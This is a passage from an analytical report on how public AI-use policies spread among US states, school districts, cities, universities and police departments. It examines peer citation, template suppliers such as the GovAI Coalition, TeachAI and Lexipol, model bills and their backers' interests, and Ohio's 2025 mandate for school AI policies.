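Peer influence looks weak by the same measures. Fifteen of the 36 cite no other state, and the other 21 make 61 citations between them. In eight of those citations, the citing state adopts something specific. Another 36 are footnotes or entries in a reference list, and 17 are entries in a list of resources. North Carolina and Ohio both adopted Washington's "Human–AI–Human" model, in which a person starts and finishes any work involving AI, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for putting guidance into practice.

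Most citations are to a few states that published early, chiefly Oregon, North Carolina and Washington. Publishing early explains only part of this, because California published in September 2023, a month after Oregon and before the other two, and only four states cite it.

The count of eight adoptions is fragile because it depends on one researcher's judgment. On a second reading, the researcher reclassified two passages citing Washington from references to adoptions, which raised the total from six to eight. The change looks right, since the passages used the phrases "borrowed from" and "as adapted from". The paper's first author also helped write Washington's guidance, as the paper discloses.

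### Does the guidance fit the state?

If state officials wrote for their own schools, their documents should differ where the schools differ. States with many rural residents should be more likely to discuss rural districts, and states with more money to discuss training or budgets. Memon and colleagues ran 16 such tests on population, resources and politics, each comparing the states that mention a topic with those that don't.

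Only one of the 16 tests found a clear difference. In states that discuss tribal communities, the median share of Native pupils is 10.3%, against 0.4% elsewhere (p = 0.001). With that many tests, chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05, but this one is also below the strict corrected threshold of 0.003 (0.05 divided by 16). States that mention rural learners tend to be less rural than the others (a median of 16.6% against 28.1%), the opposite of what one would expect, though chance could easily account for that. For every topic, the states that discuss it did not differ significantly from the others in spending per pupil, broadband access or the share of Democrats in the legislature.

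One would expect that pattern if officials everywhere assembled their guidance from the same national material, but it is weaker evidence of this than it looks. With only 36 documents in the sample, the tests could miss moderate differences. Several topics appear in almost every document, so they provide almost no variation to compare. The researchers also recorded only whether a topic appears, so a state that wrote 20 pages on rural schools counts the same as one that wrote a sentence.

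Memon and colleagues conclude that the states are interdependent, contrary to the familiar picture of independent "laboratories of democracy". That seems right for the shared core, but their figures on the other sources also show a good deal of separate work, or at least separate reading. Only 47% of the documents commit to a regular review, and the lack of one matters more once districts have copied the text.

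### From state guidance to district policy

Some states give school districts ready-made wording that they can adopt by filling in only their name. Ohio supplies a template policy. In Alabama's guidance, the clause on keeping a register of AI risks begins "The (replace with the name of LEA)", where LEA stands for local education agency.

It is hard to say how many local policies draw on state guidance. *Study: The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (Britten, 2026), an EdSurge analysis of 122 districts and schools, found that 63% were in states with official guidance but only 15.6% referred to it in their own policies. That is about 77 and 19 places, so even if all 19 were in states with guidance, about three quarters of the 77 didn't mention it. Britten concludes that state guidance isn't reliably reaching local policy.

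Those figures would miss uncited borrowing, and there are signs of it in Virginia. An executive order there in January 2024 directed the state to issue guidelines on AI in schools. Its principles, including "Do not Harm", recur in many of the local documents that George Mason University researchers examined, according to *AI Is Already in Virginia's Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). Districts can also share an adviser, whose influence a count of citations could miss. The chief executive of AI for Education told Tech Policy Press that it has helped more than 40 districts write guidelines. Britten's 15.6% is therefore a minimum for state influence, which could be much higher.

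### Cities and counties

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, examined public AI policies from 21 American cities and counties. Maddy Dwyer, who co-wrote the analysis, said in Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025) that localities had largely developed these policies by borrowing language and content from other governments and organisations. The center's own summary lists reliance on federal, state and other local guidance first among five common trends.

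The word "largely" is a judgement from reading the policies, and Route Fifty doesn't count shared sentences. Its other counts suggest that cities borrowed selectively. Fourteen of the 21 policies make staff ultimately responsible for how they use AI, and at least a dozen deal with disclosure. If every city had adopted one template whole, almost all of the policies would contain both.

Local governments that share a concern for accountability also deal with it differently. Santa Cruz County, California, requires staff to put a notice on anything they used AI to create, and Seattle requires public documentation of the AI systems in use. Baltimore's 2024 executive order prohibits staff from using AI output in decisions or public communications unless they have checked or refined it. Lebanon, New Hampshire, threatens staff who break its policy with discipline and possibly dismissal. Officials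 in each place may well have borrowed the idea of accountability, but they decided locally what it would require.

The sample covers only 21 of roughly 22,000 cities and counties, or about one in a thousand (Route Fifty, *How local governments can prioritize responsible AI adoption*, 2025). It also dates from spring 2025, and places that had published a policy by then may have been unusually interested in the subject. Late adopters have more texts to choose from and might copy more.

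How much content the rules appear to share also depends on the researcher's categories. According to The Living Library's summary of *Understanding local government responsible AI strategy*, Anne David and colleagues examined 26 local government documents from several countries and found that accountability was among the least common characteristics. The Center for Democracy and Technology found accountability in two thirds of its sample. The two groups read different documents and may have meant different things by the word.

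### The same rules with different answers

Researchers have examined universities more closely than cities. Universities have more staff than most towns, but they too write their own rules, and they all had to respond to AI at the same time. In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 694 documents from 101 highly ranked American universities and identified nine recurring rules, each found at 77 or more of the universities. All 101 have documents telling students to check with their instructor before using AI, 98 hold students accountable for errors in AI output, and 96 have a rule on disclosure.

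These counts are high partly because the researchers first read 150 documents to find recurring rules and then counted those rules everywhere. The counts also show how often rules cover the same subjects, but the wording varies. In interviews with 20 students and 20 instructors, Mehreen and colleagues found that warning students that it is dishonest to pass off AI text as their own could lead them to hide their use of AI, while holding them accountable for inaccurate content could encourage them to be open about it. A university that rewrites a borrowed rule may therefore change its effect without meaning to.

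Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, tested how such rules work in practice by applying 15 invented cases to the public policies of 20 Australian universities. In one case, a student discloses that AI rewrote the language of an essay. Poudyal classified each of the 300 combinations of case and policy as clearly permitted, permitted with conditions, a potential breach, clearly prohibited or indeterminate. None was clearly permitted and 120 were clearly prohibited. Another 153, about half, were potential breaches or indeterminate, so a careful reader could not be sure whether the policy allowed that use of AI.

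To measure how far the universities disagreed on each case, Poudyal used normalised Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(5)

Here pᵢ is the share of universities in category i. H is 0 if all 20 universities fall in one category, 0.43 if they split evenly between two, and 1 if they spread evenly over all five. The universities disagreed most about disclosed language rewriting and a disclosed paragraph drafted by AI. All 20 agreed when the assessment explicitly banned AI.

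Some of the disagreement may come from the classification. A second person independently classified 75 of the combinations without AI assistance and agreed with Poudyal on 43. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.395. The exact totals are therefore unreliable, but when two trained readers reach different conclusions from the same policy, that is also evidence that the policy is unclear.

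Poudyal's explanation matters for any comparison of texts. One university may tell students to ask their educator about using AI, while another allows AI only with the educator's permission. The two clauses look alike and would probably appear in otherwise similar paragraphs. But if the educator never mentions AI, the first leaves the student without an answer and the second prohibits it. Because the default takes only a few words to state, two policies could easily score as highly similar and still differ on it.

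These texts are often vague. Manikonda and Outlaw's *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026) found that weaker words such as "may" and "can" outnumbered strong ones such as "must" and "prohibited" in 95% of 130 American university policies. It also found only eight business schools with an AI policy of their own, and six of those policies differed in content from the policy of the school's own university.

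### Similarity without borrowing

The national and transnational public AI registers that Das and Guha compared show how documents can resemble one another without copying. Every register lists the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, which governments could think to include independently. Less obvious fields are rare. Only the United States register includes a way to appeal, and only the Dutch and American registers cover risks.

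The share of fields that two registers had in common ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. Chile's and Colombia's registers were the most alike, but this may not reflect regional influence, since Mexico's was almost as close to a European repository. Shared unusual features, such as an odd list of banned uses in the same order in two AI policies, are therefore better evidence of borrowing than shared ordinary ones, such as a duty to protect confidential data.

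### Copying without reading, and drafting by chatbot

In the September 2026 post on Coates' Canons, a University of North Carolina lawyer observes that a number of state and local AI policies contain substantially similar terms, some of which seem impractical, illogical or unnecessary. The lawyer gives no count, so this is an expert's impression. The first of the post's 14 recommendations is "Don't just copy and paste." The post also describes how one common device, sorting AI uses into low, medium and high risk, can be impractical. Without further explanation, employees can't tell from the labels what they are allowed to do.

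A clause that made sense where it was written can also be wrong or incomplete where it is copied. In North Carolina, the prompts an official types into a chatbot for work, and the answers, are public records unless an exception applies. A policy copied from a state with a narrower records law might not mention them, and they could end up in an employee's personal account, where the town can't easily retrieve them. North Carolina's wiretapping law may also forbid employees to send an AI notetaker to a meeting they don't attend, unless a participant agrees. Similarly, a general city policy may not cover a police department's use of facial identification or of software that drafts reports from body-camera footage.

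Local governments can now also ask a chatbot to draft a policy instead of writing their own. The post describes a test in which ChatGPT, asked for an AI policy for a North Carolina local government, produced 28 sections, many of them redundant. An editor can fix the length. More seriously, the draft contained judgements that no official had made about which actions to prohibit and how risky various uses are. A template at least comes from people who discussed such choices for some real or typical organisation. This was a single prompt, and a better one might produce a shorter draft, but it would still leave a town with decisions it hadn't made.

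The post advises towns to involve a lawyer and IT leaders in drafting. This is good advice for a city but nearly useless to a borough with four employees, the kind of place most likely to copy. Such a borough is probably safer with a decent template than a homemade policy, provided somebody reads the template and deletes what doesn't apply. The U.S. Conference of Mayors playbook leaves room for this editing, since its next step after drafting from others' examples is to consult the community and revise. But a town short of time can skip that step and still publish a policy.

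### Which parts places copy and which they change

General principles and references to law spread most easily between places. Nearly all of Virginia's school divisions say that AI should support teachers without replacing them, but they word it differently. Augusta County wants AI to "augment, not replace" human judgement, while Culpeper County calls it "an instructional assistant". Lee and colleagues found much less agreement on guidance that teachers could act on. One county names MagicSchool as its only approved generative tool for student activities, another recommends Gemini, NotebookLM and a district ChatGPT workspace to its educators, and many name no tools.

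Places copy the idea of duties such as disclosure and human review, but vary who must carry them out, when, and what happens if they don't. Lists of approved tools depend on each place's contracts, so they are hard to copy without changes. Some clauses come out of local politics. Austin's resolution on AI requires an annual public audit and bars the city from using AI to significantly alter existing job classifications without notice and consultation, according to Smart Cities Dive. The president of the union local that represents city workers welcomed the resolution. A drafter working from a standard template would be unlikely to include the clause on job classifications without union pressure.

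Most verbatim copying is therefore probably harmless on its own, because it repeats principles that almost nobody disputes and that rule out very little. Copying operative clauses, such as a default for unforeseen cases, is riskier because they decide what staff may do. These clauses are also short, and the available comparisons measure them least well.

### What copying leaves open about motive

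Even word-for-word copying doesn't show why a state copied. Wyoming's officials may have read a dozen documents and judged TeachAI's the best, wanted guidance that looked like other states', or needed something by a deadline. The guidance also adapts material from Washington State, so its drafters looked at more than one source, but that fits all three explanations.

Officials' questions reveal a little more. In late 2023 Kate Garman Burns, then director of MetroLab Network, a non-profit working with 45 local governments on AI policy, said cities most often asked her "what are you hearing that other people are doing?" (*With little federal guidance, US cities take lead on AI policymaking*, The Christian Science Monitor). This sounds like emulation, but the oldest city policies were only months old, so nobody could have told the cities much about results. Some of those policies are now three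 years old, so cities have less excuse for asking only what others are doing.

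## Who writes the templates, and what do they stand to gain?

An official who asks what other places are doing usually ends up with somebody's ready-made text. By late 2026 an American school board could choose among templates from a network of cities, a law firm, teachers' unions, a conservative parents' group and a campaign for a five-year pause on AI in schools. These templates differ widely in what they allow. A busy board probably won't compare them, so its policy may depend a good deal on which one it sees first.

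### Cities writing for other cities

The GovAI Coalition began with a purchasing problem. By its own account, staff in San José's digital privacy team asked companies in 2023 how their products handled personal data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Staff in other governments had run into the same reluctance. San José called a meeting in the first week of November 2023, and about 50 agencies came. By March 2024 more than 150 state and local governments had joined, and the coalition published its first templates that month.

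The best known is the AI FactSheet, a form on which a vendor describes a system's capabilities, performance and suitable conditions of use during a purchase. The coalition compares it to the nutrition facts on food. A model contract addendum binds the vendor to ten provisions on issues such as bias, human oversight and auditing. An incident response plan covers what staff should do if a system leaks confidential information or keeps producing wrong answers. A general AI policy, which a city council can adopt, ties these documents together.

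Public employees wrote all of this. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) credits working groups led by staff from cities such as San Antonio and Long Beach, who put in hundreds of hours outside their normal jobs. It also credits a team of five in San José who ran the effort. Companies can join and attend meetings, but only government agencies can vote for the board or sit on it. Of all the suppliers, the coalition probably has interests closest to those of the places that adopt its text.

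Residents' interests differ from those of the officials who drafted the policy, because the officials also use the tools. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, which the coalition uses in full as its template, requires staff to report any harm to a supervisor and the privacy officer. It also requires an agency to stop using a system that no longer benefits residents, but it leaves that judgment to the agency's own privacy officer. It gives residents no procedure for contesting a decision that AI helped to make.

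The template also assumes a large organisation, with separate duties for a chief information officer, a security officer, an AI officer, a legal office, a purchasing office and an executive office. Agencies may give the AI officer's job to somebody else, and the coalition says its templates suit even the smallest towns. But in a borough with four employees, one clerk could hold most of these roles and review her own purchase.

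The template probably explains some of the matching bans in city policies. Its sample list of prohibited uses includes emotion analysis, social scoring, manipulation of people's behaviour, and fully automated decisions that substantially affect people without meaningful human oversight. San José and Seattle ban some of the same things, and Nashville's ban on automated decisions is very close to the template's wording. San José may have contributed its list to the template rather than copied it. In a margin note, the drafters tell agencies to replace the sample list with their own, so a city that keeps the whole list hasn't followed their instructions.

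For the year to March 2025, the coalition aimed to have 100 agencies adopt policies or practices based on its templates, and to collect 200 completed FactSheets and 45 short accounts of AI projects. The adoption target measures reach, so an agency that adopted a policy and then ignored it would still count. The project accounts are more useful for learning, because the form asks agencies to record pitfalls as well as successes.

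### Associations and their partners

School boards associations supply policies on many subjects, including bullying and bus routes, so they are an obvious place for a district to look for AI wording. In autumn 2025, the Montana School Boards Association released AI language that GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026) calls "boilerplate". In June 2026, districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of it to adopt and what to modify. They were slower and more selective than the word "boilerplate" suggests, but three districts are too few to show what is typical.

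An association that answers to school boards has good reason to write text that boards can easily adopt and defend, and less reason to add rights for parents or teachers that would bind its own members. A law firm that offers boards a sample policy has a similar incentive, because a board that likes the sample may hire the firm. The sample policy from F3 Law (2026) has the governing board authorise the ethical and legal use of AI as a supplement to classroom instruction.

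Most state guidance for schools cites the toolkit from TeachAI, which has more mixed backing. Code.org founded TeachAI in 2023 with the testing organisation ETS, the educators' association ISTE, Khan Academy and the World Economic Forum. Khan Academy offers schools its own AI tutor, and Code.org's donors include Microsoft, Amazon and Google. TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025) contains sample guidance, letters to parents and staff, and a student agreement. Its licence lets anyone adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit the toolkit and share the result on the same terms, which helps explain why Wyoming's guidance includes a whole template.

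TeachAI's *Sample Guidance* tells districts that the output of generative tools can be inaccurate, misleading or incomplete, so it doesn't read like advertising. Any tilt is in the toolkit's purpose, which is to offer a framework for "incorporating AI in an education system". A district that starts there will mostly discuss how to use AI and may never discuss whether to.

The partnership with industry is more direct in Britain. The National Governance Association's *Artificial intelligence (AI) toolkit and policy builder* (2026), developed with Google for Education, gives school governors definitions, an account of risks and benefits, and advice on choosing AI tools. Google sells such tools to schools, which doesn't prove that it influenced the advice on choosing them, but governors would be wise to get a second opinion on that part. The format makes thoughtless copying harder than usual,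 because the policy builder consists of discussion points and examples, and the association supplies slides for a board to discuss before it drafts anything.

### Groups that want less AI

Opponents of AI in schools have begun to supply templates too. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit*, from a union of 117,000 educators, calls for a moratorium on all generative AI products that pupils use directly. It contains sample information requests, contract language, three resolutions for school committees and a district AI policy. One page, created by the Somerville Educators' Union, lists lost union work and jobs among AI's dangers, alongside harm to pupils' thinking and privacy. The union would gain from slower adoption, and it doesn't hide this. It also demands that districts bargain over AI, which would give it a say in every later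 revision.

Its national parent, the National Education Association (NEA), takes a much warmer view of AI. The NEA's sample school board policy commits districts to "evidence-based" AI and recognises the technology's potential. A Massachusetts district could therefore get two different policies from affiliated unions, and would be wrong to treat either as what teachers in general want.

The *Student-First AI Policy* is a template for parents and other residents to take to their school board. The Parabola Center for Law and Policy, a charity, wrote it with the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Critical Internet Studies Institute. The policy would require a district to check any AI tool for pupils against strict standards of safety, privacy and effectiveness. As evidence of what companies want from schools, the drafters cite an internal Google presentation, released in court documents,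 on winning users' loyalty "early, and potentially for life".

The template was still new when Wintersmith and Rath interviewed the center's director on Boston public radio on 30 November 2026 (*New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*, 2026), so nobody can yet know how it works in practice. The template follows Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), a temporary ban with two exceptions. The moratorium invites users to replace the word "District" with a city, a state or any other body. Campaigners had already had some success, since the New York City and Los Angeles school districts had declared their own moratoriums in September.

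These three templates are not fully independent of one another. Fairplay helped write two of them, and the Massachusetts Teachers Association, which wrote its own, was one of the groups consulted on the Parabola Center's. If the drafters misjudged something, such as how much independent evidence a vendor can realistically supply, all three templates could easily contain the same mistake.

Parents' groups concentrate on consent. The template from Moms for Liberty, a conservative group, requires an annual written notice listing every approved AI tool, its vendor and the pupil data it collects, and parental consent before a pupil uses AI in school. A guide from the National Parents Union (2026) also tells families to expect explicit, informed consent. Both groups organise parents, and a consent clause gives parents power, so politics explains little of this agreement.

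### One clause in three templates

The suppliers' interests are clearest in the evidence they require before an institution may approve a tool. The third template in this comparison comes from ExcelinEd, an education policy group that former Florida governor Jeb Bush founded. Its *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures, so it would reach districts through state law.

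| Template | What comes before approval | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition | A risk review by the agency and a completed FactSheet | Mainly the vendor |
| ExcelinEd | Alignment with federal evidence standards, or a contract that ties payment to pupils' results; for emerging tools, a supervised pilot | The vendor or researchers; independent reviewers in a pilot |
| Parabola Center | Evidence that the product meets standards of safety, privacy and effectiveness | Somebody independent of the vendor |

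Suppose a company offers an AI reading tutor, and its own study found that pupils improved. Under the coalition's policy, the company would report its results on the FactSheet, and the agency could approve the tutor if it judged the risks acceptable in its review. Under the Parabola Center's policy, the district would have to reject the tutor until someone independent had tested it. Few AI products for schools have much independent evidence, so this clause would probably be close to a ban at first.

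ExcelinEd's clause is harder to classify. *Preparing Our Schools* would require operators to show that their products clearly align with the evidence standards in the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools. Those standards have four tiers. The top tier requires a well-run experiment, while the lowest requires only a research-based reason to expect good results and some effort to study them. A vendor could meet the lowest tier with very little data, so the clause is only as strict as the tier a state insists on. Under the payment option, the evidence arrives after pupils have started using the product, but the company loses money if the product fails, which gives it a reason not to oversell.

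The coalition's clause covers everything a city might buy, including traffic-prediction software, for which trials with pupils would make little sense. But it relies heavily on vendors' own claims about their products. Its drafters were dealing with vendors who were reluctant to share information, so they saw a completed form as progress.

Some templates have no such clause. TeachAI's sample letter to staff ties software approval to data privacy and warns against putting personal information into tools without an approved privacy agreement, so a tool that teaches nothing could still meet its conditions. AFT (2026), a plan from the American Federation of Teachers, goes further than any of these templates on the source of the evidence by calling for an independent research consortium whose studies the industry doesn't pay for. The union does deal with the industry in other ways. It has a memorandum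 of agreement with Microsoft, which the Parabola Center recommends that districts compare with their own vendor contracts.

### How often legislators copy model bills

Nobody has counted how many local policies come from each supplier, but there is a count for state and federal bills. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared three model bills with 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. One model bill reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software and so has a direct interest in rules on automated hiring. Another came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the third from ALEC, a network of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses.

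The researchers split every text into sentences and kept those with at least ten words. They scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions it would take to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model bill each scored 80% or more against a sentence in it.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
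| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the sample, matched a template from any of the three suppliers. Many of the others had no reason to match, since roughly 30% only set up task forces. A fairer comparison is with the 319 bills on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, but all 25 would make up only 8% of that group even if they all belonged to it. The matching rule also misses borrowing of fewer than ten sentences, and the researchers trimmed 245 long bills to the passages around AI terms, which could have removed some matches. Legislators may also have copied from model bills outside the study. Still, these three suppliers evidently didn't write most American AI legislation.

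Matches with Workday's bill fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. In March 2024 the news site The Record had published the template and shown that several state bills resembled it. Pham and colleagues suggest that this coverage and the campaigning against the bill may have contributed to the decline. If so, exposing a supplier's interest can discourage legislators from using its text. But the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If a match were equally likely in either year, at least five of the six would come in 2024 about 11% of the time. The 2025 data also cover only three and a half months.

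It is also unclear who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 matched Workday's text before that text was public. Workday may have shared a draft with legislators, or it may have built its template from their bills. ALEC finished its model in August 2024, after most legislatures had adjourned for the year, so the two matching bills from 2024 may well be sources for the model rather than copies of it.

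The ACLU has a stake too. It endorsed the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the title on data security. Pham and colleagues disclose the endorsement and note that calling something a model bill doesn't imply that it is good or bad.

### Lexipol, a company that sells police rules

Templates matter far more in American policing, where one private company, Lexipol, writes policy manuals for a large share of departments. Eagly and Schwartz (2018) traced the company's history in *Lexipol: The Privatization of Police Policymaking*, using court records, interviews and records requests to California's 200 largest police and sheriff's departments.

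Bruce Praet, a lawyer and former officer, specialised in defending police against lawsuits. A 1959 California law protected agencies from certain damages if they had a written policy on vehicle chases, so in the late 1990s Praet's firm wrote one for its clients. Having a policy was enough to qualify, which gave agencies a strong incentive to buy one off the shelf. Praet then built a whole manual from the policies of the police department in Fullerton, California, and by 2002 about 40 agencies were using the firm's manuals. In 2003 he founded Lexipol with two partners. By 2017 the company served 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states.

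Small departments rely on Lexipol most. Among the California agencies in the study, 95% of those with fewer than 100 officers subscribed, compared with 20% of those with 1,000 or more. Price explains much of the difference. Lexipol charged Calaveras County, with 50 deputies, $8,600 for the first year. Its sales staff told Long Beach that most small and mid-sized agencies assign an officer to maintain their manual, that this can take 50 to 80% of the officer's time, and that an officer can cost more than $100,000 a year. By that estimate, maintaining a manual in-house can cost more than $50,000 a year. Some departments pay nothing because their insurer covers the subscription, and one California insurer gave more than 100 agencies access.

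Insurers pay because Lexipol markets its manuals as protection against lawsuits. Its promotional material claimed that Oregon agencies that fully adopted its policies had 45% fewer litigated claims than agencies that didn't take part. When Eagly and Schwartz asked for evidence, the company gave them no study or data. Even if the difference was real, it could be because better-run departments were more likely to subscribe.

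Avoiding lawsuits and protecting the public often call for the same rule, since officers who behave better get sued less. The two goals diverge when a rule goes beyond what the courts require, because a department that breaks its own stricter rule gives the people suing it an argument. *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform* (2022), by the law professors Eagly and Schwartz, reports that Lexipol declined to require officers to try to calm a situation before using force, and declined to ban chokeholds outright. After California allowed police to use force only when necessary, Lexipol told its California subscribers that nothing had changed. Praet defended the company's general approach to The Appeal, arguing that agencies shouldn't restrict officers more than the Supreme Court does. Eagly and Schwartz counter that keeping so much discretion may itself expose departments to lawsuits.

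Lexipol now also supplies rules on AI. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024), a template for a fictional Anytown Police Department, has the head of the agency approve every generative AI system, its uses and its users in advance, and appoint an AI coordinator. Lexipol labels both clauses "best practice", meaning that a department may change them with caution, whereas it labels other text as required by law. The approval clause is stricter than many city policies, but it does not specify what evidence the head of the agency should look for.

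The template has reached police departments. Bozeman Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), from Montana, carries Lexipol's copyright line. It requires officers to state in any document they create with generative AI that they used it and have reviewed the text in detail. Milwaukee Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the department's own instruction, but one sentence is the same as Lexipol's except that it uses "generative AI" instead of "GenAI" and "ordinance" instead of "rule". Milwaukee may have taken the sentence from Lexipol or from another department that had. Residents can tell who drafted Bozeman's rule from the copyright line, but they would have to compare the texts to find the link in Milwaukee's.

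The company still sells its advice partly on fear of legal trouble. Lexipol (2026) advertised a webinar on AI in April by warning of "a credibility crisis or a legal issue". Police1, a police news site that Lexipol owns, ran a sponsored article on AI and liability that contained an advertisement for Lexipol's policy service. Lexipol did promise that the webinar would go beyond the usual instruction that a human should review all output, which is more than many free templates offer.

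### What small bodies gain and give up

The argument for templates is that small institutions lack expertise. Most police departments have nobody on staff who can judge whether AI-written reports are reliable or save money, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Most townships and small school districts are probably in the same position, and a template gives them the work of people who have thought about the subject for months.

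Templates can also give small buyers bargaining power. A company can more easily ignore one town's questions about data than a form that hundreds of agencies use. The company also benefits, because it can answer once instead of filling in a different questionnaire for every customer. Vendors seem to respond to organised pressure. Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (2026), reports that Microsoft made safety and privacy commitments amid a nationwide push to ban AI in schools, though we can't tell from the timing alone whether the push led to them.

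Subscribers to a paid service get updates too. After California passed a law on AI in police reports, Lexipol's manual included a matching clause requiring officers to disclose AI use in official reports. El Segundo Police Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Police Reports* (2026) reproduces the clause. Subscribers can accept such changes with a click, while towns that copy a free template have to notice changes themselves. The GovAI Coalition planned a second version of its templates for March 2025, but a town that had pasted the first into its handbook would have kept the old text unless someone there noticed the update. The template on San José's website takes its definition of an AI system from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the citation is out of date, though the definition still works.

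The case against templates is that they carry their writers' priorities. Teachers' unions write about jobs, parents' groups about consent, and a company founded by a lawyer who defended the police writes about lawsuits. Each may be right about its own subject, but a town that adopts one template whole will tend to neglect the others. ExcelinEd's model bill, for instance, lets companies use pupils' data to improve their models if the data no longer identifies anyone and the district approves. The companies benefit from this, and a parent might want a say in it.

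A drafter with a stake in the rules does less harm when adopters know who it is and can choose someone else. Lexipol's subscribers know who wrote their manual but not who decided its contents, because the company didn't publish its reasons or its staff's credentials. Praet said under oath that it had no designated expert on any specific topic. Lexipol's copyright also makes it harder for departments to share policies with each other, as they traditionally did. Eagly and Schwartz don't claim that Lexipol's policies are worse than home-made ones, and they note that some of the same criticisms apply to departments that write their own.

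They recommend that departments treat a bought manual as a starting point, and that non-profits and scholars write alternatives that are as easy to use. Some alternatives now exist for AI. San Diego's police oversight commission included the Future Policing Institute's *A Model Policy for the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in its papers for a public committee meeting in September 2025, nine months before the city's police department issued its order on AI. A department that adopts a free model policy still has to find someone to adapt it to state law and keep it current, which is the work small departments pay Lexipol to do.

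## What do state mandates and rivalry between places change?

Small local bodies often have no policy when they have nobody to adapt a template, but some American states now require one. Such mandates are coercion, and Ohio's is the fullest example so far.

### Ohio's deadline

In 2025 Ohio's legislature used the state budget, House Bill 96, to require schools to adopt policies on AI. Section 3301.24 of the Ohio Revised Code gave the state education department until 31 December 2025 to write a model policy. It gave every school district, community school (Ohio's term for a charter school) and STEM school until 1 July 2026 to adopt a policy, which can be the state's model. The section doesn't specify what a local policy must contain or require districts to send it to anyone, and it sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

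Andrew Brenner, who chairs the state Senate's education committee, told the Dayton Daily News that he and many colleagues felt it was time for schools to decide how they would use AI. The newspaper reviewed school board policies in its area and found eight districts with rules on AI and many without. Dayton's district had recently authorised the purchase of AI tools for an alternative school but had no policy on using them. The Ohio School Boards Association already offered its members a free template policy, but it saw no real trend towards adopting one.

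The department released its model on 30 December 2025, which left districts six months. They could adopt it as written or customise it (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025). A district that adopts it as written need do little more than insert its name and decide whether to convene a new AI working group or extend the job of an existing one. The model, *AI in Education* (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025), bars any tool the district hasn't approved. Teachers may not set an assignment that needs a tool the district can't provide, and AI-generated work must not replace a pupil's own. Under the model, districts must review the policy "often", but no interval is set.

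The model is also partly borrowed. It takes its definition of artificial intelligence from federal law, its definition of generative AI from an Ohio administrative rule, and its definition of an AI tool from the school boards association's sample policy. The department also describes an earlier toolkit, launched by the state with the AI Education Project (aiEDU), as a foundation for the model.

*Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), by the law firm KJK, concludes that a district can comply by adopting the model policy verbatim, but that doing so leaves gaps. The firm sells policy reviews to school boards, so it has a reason to find gaps, but some of those it lists are easy to confirm. For example, the model policy doesn't cover software that claims to detect AI writing. One study that KJK cites found that such detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of essays by non-native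 English writers. A district could therefore comply with the mandate and still punish a pupil based on a detector's score.

KJK worries most about the gap on special education. In *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System*, a 2025 decision that binds federal courts in Ohio, a dyslexic student graduated with a 3.4 grade average. He dictated topics to a computer, had a program such as ChatGPT write the papers and ran the results through Grammarly. The court held that the school system had denied him the appropriate education that federal law guarantees, because the tools did the work without teaching him to read. Ohio's model mentions special education only by putting special education teachers on the working group and suggesting that districts review their related policies.

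Some districts did much more than fill in their names. Columbus City Schools, the state's largest district with 46,000 students, adopted its policy on 31 March 2026. It made Microsoft Copilot its main AI service and, according to KJK, has no agreement that would let staff use consumer ChatGPT with student data. The superintendent of Mad River schools, near Dayton, told WHIO that his district had spent about three years on the subject (*Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools*, 2026). The district wrote a playbook, including a list of approved tools, over three sessions with the county's educational service centre. The Morning Journal's *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Beaver Local was still working on its policies in June with an outside body called ACCESS. The article wrongly said that state law requires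 districts to adopt "a model policy", which could lead a school board to think that it had no choice about the text.

No one seems to have published a count of the districts that adopted the model unchanged. Section 3301.24 doesn't require districts to file their policies, so anyone counting would have to collect hundreds of them. The Dayton Daily News reported that the budget also required the department to gather data on how schools use AI, but section 3301.24 contains no such requirement.

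Even a full count would miss many of the differences. In an interview for Tech & Learning's *Ohio Is The First State To Mandate School Districts Have A Formal AI Policy*, Christopher Lockhart, the chief information officer in Columbus, advises districts to leave product names out of the policy and put them in administrative guidelines, which the superintendent can change without another board vote. Two districts that follow this advice could have identical policies but allow quite different things in class. In *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?*, Haq (2026) reports that each district is implementing its policy in its own way, as we would expect from such a general mandate.

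### Tennessee's earlier law

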